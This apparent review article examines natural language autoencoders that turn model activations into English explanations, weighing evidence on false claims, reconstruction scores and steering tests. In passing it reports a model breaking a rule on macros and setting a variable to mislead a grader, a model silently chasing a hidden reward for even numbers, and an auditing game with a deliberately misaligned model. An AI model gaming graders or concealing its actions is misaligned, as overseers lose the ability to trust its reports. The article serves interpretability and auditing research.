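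The researchers also explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if many errors are random, since a verbalizer that makes up a name will probably make up a different one next time. Repetition is a weaker check on errors with a common cause, which can recur because neighboring activations are often similar and the same verbalizer reads all of them.

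Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sought evidence from outside the autoencoder by comparing its explanations with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations. They report strong agreement but say it is hard to measure, because explanations tend to be more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. The agreement therefore supports the explanations' themes much more than their details.

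In a post for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, Lin and Chanin (2026) similarly gave the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation. Its description sometimes matched the feature's existing label. When they passed existing labels to the reconstructor, the rebuilt vectors almost always matched the features' directions very poorly, perhaps because the method was flawed. They call all of this unscientific and ask other researchers for evaluations that are harder to game.

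### False claims persist through training

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, further training should gradually remove the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this was likely, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. It was high enough that they advise skepticism about any individual factual claim. They find the flat rate somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that reconstruction training does not directly encourage confabulation. Writing quality declined steadily, which did not surprise them because the reward does not measure it.

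When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining these claims with writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat rate for the Claude models, because the studies used different target models and a different model to write the warm-start texts. Lek and colleagues also counted any claim that the source text failed to support, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted those that were verifiably false. But neither team found that better reconstruction made explanations more accurate.

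The errors seem avoidable without making explanations less informative. Lek and colleagues built a variant called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Unlike the ordinary loss, this rewards explanations such as "left or right" in the four-direction example. On all three models, explanations became about as useful as with ordinary training, while the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its starting level.

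Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewarded true claims more directly, using a judge model to compare explanations with the source text and several continuations of it. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except the one for added concepts. This method requires something to check claims against, which gives up part of the round trip's appeal. They also instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the extra reward does not directly improve the claims that are hardest to check.

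The evidence on which claims to trust has the same gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings on deletion, specificity and repetition cover only claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues left claims about hidden computation out of their counts. These experiments did not test whether a repeated claim about a model's plans is also more reliable than an isolated one, though this is plausible.

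### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes, giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs across several tokens, and checking factual details against the transcript. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test with other methods, which may require more resources.

In one case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some explanations referred to deception, which might have alarmed an auditor, but those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not been planning to deceive anyone.

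Explanations at other tokens suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and that they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This is good evidence about where the answer came from, but the conclusion about deception still depends mostly on where the word appeared in the explanations.

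Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some explanations by editing them and using the edits to steer the model. They found that paraphrasing explanations did little harm to reconstruction, and they gave the tool to auditors in a game with a deliberately misaligned model. These experiments suggest that they did not regard a high FVE as proof that an explanation is true.

Anthropic's public announcement uses bolder language. It contrasts earlier interpretability tools, whose outputs trained researchers must interpret, with a method that "does speak for itself". The phrase is partly a pun, since the method's output is English, but the paper warns against taking that English at face value. The announcement also calls an explanation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". In the paper, training optimizes reconstruction, and the evaluations are meant to test separately whether the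 explanations are good.

The difference in wording between the announcement and the paper is clearest in a case where Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule in a training task. The model used macros after the instructions had forbidden them, and set a variable to indicate that it had not. According to the announcement, the explanations "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection, while according to the paper, they "suggest" that it was reasoning about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead that grader.

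The announcement does include the main caveats. It describes errors as the most important limitation, warns that they could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, and repeats the advice to read for themes and look for independent support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly wrote on social media that the explanations "aren't perfect, but they're often useful". The claim closest to what the score can support is in the documentation for one of the released autoencoders, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, which says that the reconstructor lets users "measure how much of it the description captured", where "it" is the meaning of an activation. Even this slightly overstates what the score shows, because a detail that matters greatly to an auditor may account for very little of the variance that FVE measures.

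## The case that reconstruction identifies a state without testing what is said of it

In its announcement, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reject this criterion. They argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that the explanation may still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for officers to find the right person without saying what that person did. Denamganaï and Dingeto have since studied a closely related question on released autoencoders by measuring how much the reconstruction worsens when a claim in an explanation becomes false.

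### Picking out a state and describing it

The main example in Šekrst and Geld is an explanation with two parts. The first names words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". They call this an identifying clause because it helps the reconstructor locate the state among all possible activations. The second is a characterizing clause, which describes what the state does in the model, presenting it as the model's decision to soften bad news.

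Suppose someone deletes the characterizing clause, or replaces it with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Either change would make the explanation worse for a reader, but the score, −‖h − ĥ‖², depends only on the activation and the rebuilt vector, not on what the state goes on to do in the model. If the clause about bad news doesn't move the rebuilt vector, deleting it doesn't change the score, so the score is no evidence that the clause is true. If the clause does move the vector, the score depends on where the vector ends up, so a false clause that moved it to the same place would get the same score.

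This follows from the formula, but it doesn't show that the score is a poor guide to truth. A thermometer responds only to the expansion of a liquid, and people trust it because the liquid expands as the temperature rises. The reconstruction score would be similarly useful if true clauses usually brought the reconstructed vector closer to the original than false ones did. They probably would in this example, because the reconstructor is a language model trained on explanations in mostly ordinary English. A mention of social class would likely move the vector toward texts about class and away from apologies.

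The argument therefore needs a falsehood that stays close to the subject, for instance that the model is reacting to bad news that the user has softened. Šekrst and Geld accept this and claim that the score ranks clauses by proximity alone, so a false clause near the right region will score as well as a true one. Experiments would have to establish how near the clause must be and how often verbalizers write such clauses.

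The two kinds of clause also overlap. An apology for a late reply and an apology for a rejected application may both begin with "sorry", so "soften bad news" helps to tell their activations apart. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this too, and use a second example to isolate the remaining problem. When a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. The two phrases would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas. Šekrst and Geld concede that a real reconstructor would not score them equally, because the activation contains much more than Texas. The example therefore shows what a reconstruction score could miss, but not how much real scores do miss.

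The descriptive words do affect the reconstruction, which could be raised as an objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation of a half-finished couplet to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, and the rebuilt vector changed enough to steer the model toward a different rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" only selects another region of the activation space, and the reconstructor produces a vector in that region. Whether the state there serves as a plan for the rhyme is a separate question, and the evidence on it came from steering the model and reading its output. A word that selected the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as high.

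They also connect the point to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person whose belief tracks the truth would give it up if it were false. Someone who believes a characterizing clause because the explanation scored well does not meet this condition if a false clause would have scored just as well.

### The deletion test reconsidered

The best evidence against this view is the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which true claims mattered most to reconstruction and unrelated false claims mattered least. Šekrst and Geld have several answers to this evidence.

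They correctly point out that every deleted claim was about the input text. These claims are what they call identifying clauses, so the test did not delete any characterizing clauses.

Šekrst and Geld also argue that the results fall in the order expected if the score measured closeness to the subject. If it measured truth, they say, it would treat all false claims alike, however close they were to the subject. This is less convincing, because a false claim close to the subject is often partly true. The explanation that wrongly mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* was still right that the text concerned Korean history. A measure that gave partial credit for partial truth would produce the same order, so the deletion results fit both interpretations.

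Their remaining answer is that a score that rewarded truth should have lowered the rate of false claims during training, but the rate stayed flat. This suggests that any pressure toward truth is weak, though it doesn't show that there is none, because opposite trends could cancel out. For example, the verbalizer might become more reliable on each kind of claim while making more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

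Replacing a true claim with a similar false one is a more direct test than deleting it.

### Rebuilding one target and choosing among rivals

Denamganaï describes the problem using referential games, which go back to the philosopher David Lewis's work on how signals get their meaning. A speaker observes something and sends a message to a listener, who acts on it. Both succeed if the action suits what the speaker observed.

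When an autoencoder trains, the verbalizer is the speaker and the reconstructor is a listener that has to rebuild the activation. Together they minimize

average of [1 − cos(h, ĥ)]

For vectors of length 1, this is half the squared distance between them. The expression contains only one activation and the vector rebuilt from one explanation of it, so it does not compare that explanation with a different explanation of the same activation.

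An auditor is playing another game. In the warfarin example, the auditor may want to know whether the model is cautious because of the danger of bleeding or because it suspects a safety test. The task is to pick the true statement c₀ from a set that also contains false statements c₁ to c_K. If S(c) is the score that a listener gives to statement c, a typical loss for training the listener would be

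average of max(0, γ − S(c₀) + highest S(cₖ))

This loss reaches zero only when the true statement scores higher than its strongest rival by at least the margin γ. With γ = 0.2, a true statement that scores 0.7 against a strongest rival at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. The reconstruction loss has no term for rivals.

The verbalizer also receives only the activation, not the alternatives the auditor has in mind, so if its explanation rules out a particular alternative, it does so by coincidence.

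Auditors often ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model suspects a test. Denamganaï shows that these fit the same game. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so asking whether the claim is true amounts to asking which of the two is. In experiments, researchers can therefore compare the two scores without deciding how high a score must be before they believe a claim.

The distinction also applies to retrieval tests, which use a description to pick out its source activation from a large pool. These tests measure where a description came from, but a description can be false of its source activation. It can also be true of other activations, as "the user is asking about a medicine" would be for many conversations.

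Denamganaï conjectures, but does not prove, that a verbalizer and reconstructor could rebuild activations perfectly yet do little better than chance at telling true accounts from false ones. In its strongest form, the conjecture is that practically every optimal pair fails this way. Denamganaï thinks that version is probably wrong, because truth and good reconstruction may go together in some kinds of data. Researchers have to measure whether they do in a real autoencoder.

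### An experiment with matched false rivals

Denamganaï tested one autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from near the end of 40 real chatbot conversations. The autoencoder's own reconstructor served as the listener in place of a human auditor. It turned each candidate text into a vector, and the candidate's score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation.

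This setup favors the autoencoder. The reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer, so it shares any wording conventions the verbalizer has developed. The comparison also uses the true activation, which a human reader could not interpret. Denamganaï therefore treats the result as an upper limit on how much a person could learn from the explanation, though a listener that used the reconstructor's output differently might do better.

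Each explanation first competed against eight explanations of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

The harder test used matched false rivals. Another model made these by changing one, two or four claims in each explanation while keeping 96 to 98% of the wording. A change counted as false if the new content did not occur in the conversation. Some rewrites only replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages", so a judge model checked whether the meaning had changed. It confirmed 48% of the rivals meant to contain one false claim. The main results use only confirmed rivals, which left 35 conversations for the one-claim comparison.

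| What the original explanation competed against | Share of comparisons won (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Explanations of other conversations | 100% |
| Rivals with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Rivals with one, two or four false claims (range) | 56.4–64.4% |
| Copies with one word swapped mechanically (range over six methods) | 48.0–50.9% |

The 60.2% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Adding more false claims made no clear difference.

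The rival explanations, edited to include a false claim, still identified their activations about as well as the originals did, as Šekrst and Geld would predict. When the reconstructor had to match each text to one of the 40 activations, it was right for 95.0% of the originals and 94.9% of the rivals. The fact that another model wrote the rivals doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the reconstructor handled another model's wording nearly as well in a separate paraphrase experiment.

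Denamganaï expected fluent, false rivals to be harder to reject than mechanical swaps, but they were easier. The swaps replaced a word without regard to whether a claim became false, for example by inserting a word from the explanation of another conversation. In paired comparisons, the original's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against the rivals than against the swaps. Only one of the three differences was significant at the 5% level, and narrowly (p = 0.048). Still, this is some evidence that the reconstructor responds weakly to truth as well as to changes in wording.

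### Why one false word costs so little

The signal is so weak because changing one word of the explanation moves the rebuilt vector only slightly compared with its existing error. In Denamganaï's measurements, the rebuilt vector typically points about 22° away from the real activation before any edit, and a one-word change moves it by about 1.6°.

The effect on the error depends on the direction of this movement. If the vector moved straight away from the activation, the error would grow to 23.6°, and if it moved straight toward it, the error would shrink to 20.4°. In fact, the average angle between the movement and the existing error was 87.8°, so the vector moved almost exactly sideways. For a movement at a right angle, the new error follows from the spherical version of Pythagoras's theorem:

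cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ 0.9272 × 0.9996 ≈ 0.9268

The new error is therefore about 22.06°. The calculated increase of 0.06° matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. The close match is partly luck, because the real movement is 2.2° off a right angle, which could add or subtract another 0.06°. But the calculation shows how a visible change in the reconstruction can leave the score almost unchanged. By comparison, substituting the explanation of another conversation increased the error by nearly 24°.

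One would expect a change unrelated to the error to move the reconstructor's output sideways. These activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large, two randomly chosen directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. The output shifts when a word changes, but the change from true to false hardly moves it away from the activation.

In one of the conversations, the explanation made nine true claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright", which made one claim false and could matter a great deal to someone seeking legal advice. A light paraphrase of the same explanation changed four words and kept all nine claims true. Across conversations, light paraphrases increased the error by 1.78° on average, about 30 times as much as a single false claim did. A false statement in the verbalizer's own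 words therefore tends to score better than a true one in slightly different words.

A small difference in score doesn't by itself explain a win rate near 50%, since any lead counts as a win, however narrow. What matters is how the average lead compares with its variation from case to case. Denamganaï models the lead as a fixed average μ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected share of wins is then

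Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A win rate of 60.2% corresponds to μ/σ of about 0.26, which means that the average advantage of the true version is only about a quarter of the typical noise.

An auditor can average away only the noise that is independent across comparisons. If all of it were independent, combining 25 comparisons would multiply μ/σ by five and raise the win rate to about 90%. But much of the noise probably comes from how the reconstructor responds to particular words. If it places "copyright" slightly closer than "trademark" to activations of this kind, it will do so every time the two words are compared.

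### Flipping claims one at a time

Dingeto ran a larger audit of a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on ordinary web text. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the explanations. Another model then flipped each claim to a false or different alternative while leaving the rest of the explanation alone. If r(z) is the rescaled cosine for explanation z, and z′ is the version with the claim flipped, the effect of the claim is

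Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

The full explanations scored 0.84 on average. Flipping a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims (about 32). The share was 4.2% with a cutoff of 0.02 and 1.6% with a cutoff of 0.10. These cutoffs seem reasonable for detecting real effects, because random fluctuations in the score were nearly always smaller than 0.02.

The result depends heavily on making clean edits. The model used for the final audit made valid edits 99.3% of the time, while a different editing model did so only 68.4% of the time. Most of the second model's invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim. These extra changes made the share of claims that affected the score look about seven times as large, which would have made the autoencoder look much better than it was.

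The score depends heavily on the content of the explanation as a whole, although it barely depends on any single claim. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", left 85% of the score, but masking the content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score follows the gist of the input. The claims are partly redundant. If an explanation mentions ibuprofen, warfarin, a sore knee and a danger of bleeding, changing any one of these still leaves enough to lead the reconstructor to a question about mixing medicines. The 2% figure therefore means that the score offers almost no check on any one of the other 98% of claims, not that those claims contain no information.

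Some of the missing sensitivity may be unavoidable. Dingeto trained probes to read specific facts and general topics from single activations. On a scale from random guessing (0%) to perfect accuracy (100%), the probes scored about 18% for topics but only 6% for specific facts. If an activation doesn't contain a detail, a verbalizer can only guess at it, and no reconstructor can show whether the guess is right.

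An example from Bazzani and Mossing looks like this kind of guess. The source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The explanation correctly described an event promoting Korean at an American university, but named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

Reading a later layer of the model might recover a few more of the details. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and applied the target model's own output step to activations from several layers. The correct value was among the 50 most likely tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the autoencoder reads, and in 10.1% at the latest layer tested. Most of the correct values did not appear in the top 50 at any layer tested.

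Dingeto also tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction. The reward increased, but an independent audit found no change. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which altered what the reward counted. In another attempt, a judge chose the most truthful of five explanations for each activation. This reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%, apparently because good explanations were too rare among the samples for the judge to find. Dingeto's separate experiments on synthetic data point to a different problem, in which the activation contains the right information but the two models rely on false wording to convey it.

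### How much the numbers can support

Dingeto describes the 2% figure as a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that do matter. In one control, the same kind of scoring recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test were equally insensitive, the true share of claims that matter would be around 2.1/0.28, or 7.5%. This correction is rough, since the control added topics and ranked them, whereas the audit flipped existing claims. Even with it, more than nine in ten specific claims would have little effect on the score.

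Denamganaï's win rate might also be too low, for a reason that the paper acknowledges only in part. The experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. But verbalizers make many false claims, and a rival that replaces one false claim with another gives the reconstructor nothing true to prefer. Suppose that a share t of the edited claims were true to begin with, that the original wins a share w of those comparisons, and that the rest are coin tosses. Then

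0.602 = t·w + (1 − t)·0.5

If half of the edited claims were true, w would be about 70%. If only a quarter were true, which is close to the rate Dingeto found on web text, w would be about 91%, and the reconstructor would distinguish true claims from false ones fairly well.

The mechanical swaps count against this optimistic reading. Many of them must have turned true claims into false ones, particularly when the inserted word had a different meaning and did not appear in the conversation. A reconstructor that strongly favored true claims should have rejected these copies more than half the time, but this one did not. Checking the original claims against the transcripts before making the swaps would settle the question.

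Denamganaï's sample is too small to distinguish a true win rate of 70% from one of 50%. The experiment used one autoencoder and one random seed, and 119 of the 320 places for one-claim rivals stayed empty. Dingeto's audit has many more claims, but it also covers a single released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither study tested the autoencoders for Claude models, which Anthropic's auditors use. The closest evidence for those is the deletion test on Opus 4.6, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims. That finding is in the same direction as the Qwen results but doesn't provide a comparable number.

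The reconstructor may also pick up more than the cosine shows. Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to tell original explanations from altered ones. The probe ranked the original higher 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine. The alterations changed the wording but kept the meaning, so the result shows that fine differences survive in the reconstructor's output, but nobody has yet tried the probe on matched false explanations.

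If the weakness comes from the training objective, a different objective could reduce it. Denamganaï suggests adding a term that rewards the autoencoder for ranking true accounts above false alternatives. In the closest attempt so far, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims during a final 50-step phase. They weighted a judge model's accuracy scores to account for about half of the variation in the reward.

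Accuracy improved substantially, so the verbalizer was capable of more accurate explanations than reconstruction alone had led it to write. A small part of the gain may have come from more cautious wording, since a judge's vagueness rating also rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6. This result weakens the case against natural language autoencoders in general, but it supports the narrower claim that reconstruction alone is a poor test of what an explanation says, because the improvement required a judge with access to the source text.

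The largest gap is that the experiments do not directly test whether false claims about what a state does lower the score. Both Denamganaï and Dingeto instead altered claims about the input, which Šekrst and Geld would classify as identifying clauses. The results show that even the parts of an explanation that identify an activation can be false with little effect on the score, though the original argument did not strictly need this.

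Denamganaï calls claims about the input the easy case because researchers can check them against a transcript, but they are not necessarily the easiest for a reconstructor to get right. A model's suspicion that it is being tested might change an activation far more than the difference between a trademark and a copyright does, and a false claim about that suspicion would then make the reconstruction much worse. The suspicion might also barely change the activation. To find out, researchers need activations whose internal cause they already know. Denamganaï proposes creating them by steering a model toward a particular state while leaving the transcript unchanged, so that only a listener that responds to the activation could tell the difference.

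## The case for testing explanations by intervention

Researchers steered models to check explanations before natural language autoencoders existed. They change the internal state that an explanation describes and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld treat this intervention as the standard for verification, because it can refute an explanation and its result does not depend on the explanation's wording.

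The reconstruction score lacks this independence because it was the reward used to train the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld want a check that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. One such check is whether an explanation correctly predicts how the target model will behave after its activations are changed, since training never rewarded these predictions. An explanation would earn credit in proportion to how many of its predictions came true.

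One of their historical examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and convinced a commission of experts. Then Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed. The horse had been picking up cues from the questioner's posture, which more tests under the old conditions would not have revealed.

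### Replacing Texas with California

The standard example in language models comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

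To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. Single neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept such as Texas.

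The replacement model does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. They then trace the influence of each feature on the others, remove the weak links and group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step route. This was all still a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model.

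The researchers therefore intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the best-known test, researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

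This is strong evidence because the prediction was specific. If the Texas features had accompanied the answer without causing it, replacing them should have left "Austin" in place. Random damage might have changed the answer, but it was very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers put in. They also labeled the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

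### Steering with an edited explanation

A natural language autoencoder offers a quicker way to run such tests, because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take an explanation z, edit a copy z′ and rebuild an activation from each. The difference between the two is the steering direction:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They add it to the target model's activation h at the same layer and token:

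h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here R is the reconstructor, ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ends the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for such a claim: an internal state must predict the word before the model writes it, and must have a causal effect on that word. Reading an explanation can help only with the first condition, so testing the second requires an intervention.

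For Opus 4.6, explanations at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanations, and steered only at the line break. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new ending rhymes with "grab it", so the steering may have promoted particular words without giving the model a new plan for the couplet.

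A stricter test is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". The Haiku autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the Opus autoencoder may have read the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction may be too imperfect.

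Steering succeeds more easily because it keeps the original activation and can greatly magnify the edit. In Denamganaï's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, changing one word turned the rebuilt vector by about 1.6°, a shift of roughly 3% of its length. Steering with α = 0.5 would magnify that shift about 18 times. The mouse edit changed many words, so its shift was probably larger before scaling. But the formula scales every difference to the chosen length, including one that reflects little more than an incidental choice of words.

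### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

Steering might only have made the model more likely to write "mouse", because that word appeared in the edited explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another experiment to avoid this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

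Explanations at the formula's last token described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed this to "penalized" in five explanations, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers. The edit included no instruction to choose an odd number, so the researchers concluded that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice of number.

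The experiment could also have exposed an error that reconstruction would miss. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had consistently swapped the meanings of "rewarded" and "penalized", the reconstruction score would not have changed, but the edit would have pushed the model toward even numbers, contrary to the prediction.

The behavior is fragile, however. The share of even answers depends on the size of the reward in the formula and on small numerical details of how the model runs. The researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

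### A larger test with controls

An independent experiment in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) gives clearer numbers. Vitenko trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models often break off their reasoning with a word like "Wait" to check earlier steps. Vitenko chose two paragraph breaks in each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one just before "Wait".

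The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced it with a stock text predicting either a double-check (the doubt edit) or the next step of the solution (the continue edit), and steered once with α = 0.25. The table gives the share of continuations in which the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
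|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| Continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |

Both edits worked in the predicted direction, and the random vectors had little effect. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even control edits suppressed doubt. A researcher who used strong steering without control edits could therefore mistake a general disturbance for an effect of the edit's meaning.

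Steering can put something into a model that was not there before, which limits what the method can show. The model was rarely about to express doubt before ordinary paragraphs, yet the doubt edit often made it do so. So successfully steering the model toward "mouse" doesn't prove that it had been planning "rabbit".

The continue edit has a similar problem, since it may simply be an instruction to carry on. Vitenko did not test whether stock texts would work without the verbalizer's explanations. If they did, the experiment would be evidence that the reconstructor can turn English into useful steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer reads activations correctly.

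In a reconstruction of the experiment, one explanation was right that the model had just found a contradiction, but it also included a quoted sentence that wasn't in the solution. Successful steering with one part of an explanation is therefore not evidence that the rest is correct.

The directions also depended on wording. Five paraphrases of the continue text gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754, or an angle of about 41°. Vitenko also averaged doubt edits from 35 points in one solution and applied the average throughout other solutions, but this did not reliably add doubt. All 35 points came just before the model expressed doubt, so there may have been little doubt left for the edit to add. Reversing the averaged continue direction nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs at α = 0.25.

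### Two cases checked by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked two of their findings without steering. An attribution graph supported one of them, that Opus 4.6 had computed the answer 491 before the rigged tool returned 492.

The graph did not depend on the verbalizer's wording and could have contradicted it, for instance by showing that only the tool's output influenced the answer. But the graph estimates causal effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A more direct test would be to replace the model's feature for "ends in 91" with one for another ending, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the feature for Texas.

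In the other case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Explanations that described the user as Russian led the researchers to the faulty training data, which paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

These records existed independently of the autoencoder, so they are good evidence about where the behavior came from, but weaker evidence about what the activation represented. Training on such data could teach a model to infer that a user is Russian, or only to predict a Russian answer. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the language switching, but it wouldn't show which of these the activation represented.

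### What a successful intervention leaves open

Šekrst and Geld apply the same caution to the reward experiment. Steering with the edited explanation may work like adding a line to the prompt that announces a penalty for even numbers. In that case, the result shows that the state affects the choice of number, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. For comparison, telling a driver that a bridge is closed may change the driver's route even if the driver had not been thinking about the bridge.

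Suppression experiments are less open to this objection because they add no new instruction. The Dallas suppression tests are therefore better evidence that the model was already using the state. With an autoencoder, researchers could approximate suppression by deleting a clause from the explanation instead of replacing it. They could also add the same vector to a prompt where the state should be absent. If it worked equally well there, its success on the original prompt would be poor evidence for the explanation.

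Where an intervention works is also informative. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. An ordinary instruction would probably have worked at other tokens too.

A further problem with attribution graphs is that they describe a substitute model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that when reconstructed features fully replace the corresponding activations, the substitute's top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts. Error nodes can restore an exact match on a single prompt, but the two models may still reach the same output through different computations.

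Intervening in the original model reduces this problem. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method guarantees some of the effects on earlier features. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the features manipulated in this method still come from the replacement model. In edit-and-steer tests, the vector likewise comes from the reconstructor, although the effect occurs in the target model.

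The other obstacle is the amount of work involved. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one or two hours to understand a graph, and more time to validate it. They gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Auditors could not do this much work for every explanation of a long transcript.

### Testing one clause at a time

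Šekrst and Geld therefore propose automating the edit-and-steer test and applying it to a sample of claims about what a state does. If editing a clause does not change the reconstruction, the clause remains unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the difference vector can be used to steer the model and test the clause against the model's behavior. For exploratory work, they would accept untested claims labeled as hypotheses. In an audit, they would require a claim to pass the test before it entered the record.

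The proposal needs a rule for deciding when a reconstruction has changed enough to count, since almost any edit moves the vector slightly. One option is to compare the movement with that caused by harmless paraphrases. The reconstruction score would be a poor substitute because, as Denamganaï found, an edit can move the vector while leaving its distance from the real activation almost the same.

In the warfarin example, an auditor might test the claim that the model is cautious because it suspects a safety test. The edited clause could describe the message as an ordinary question from a user. If the original claim is right, steering with this edit should make the answer less cautious. The possible results would support different conclusions:

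| Result of the edit | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
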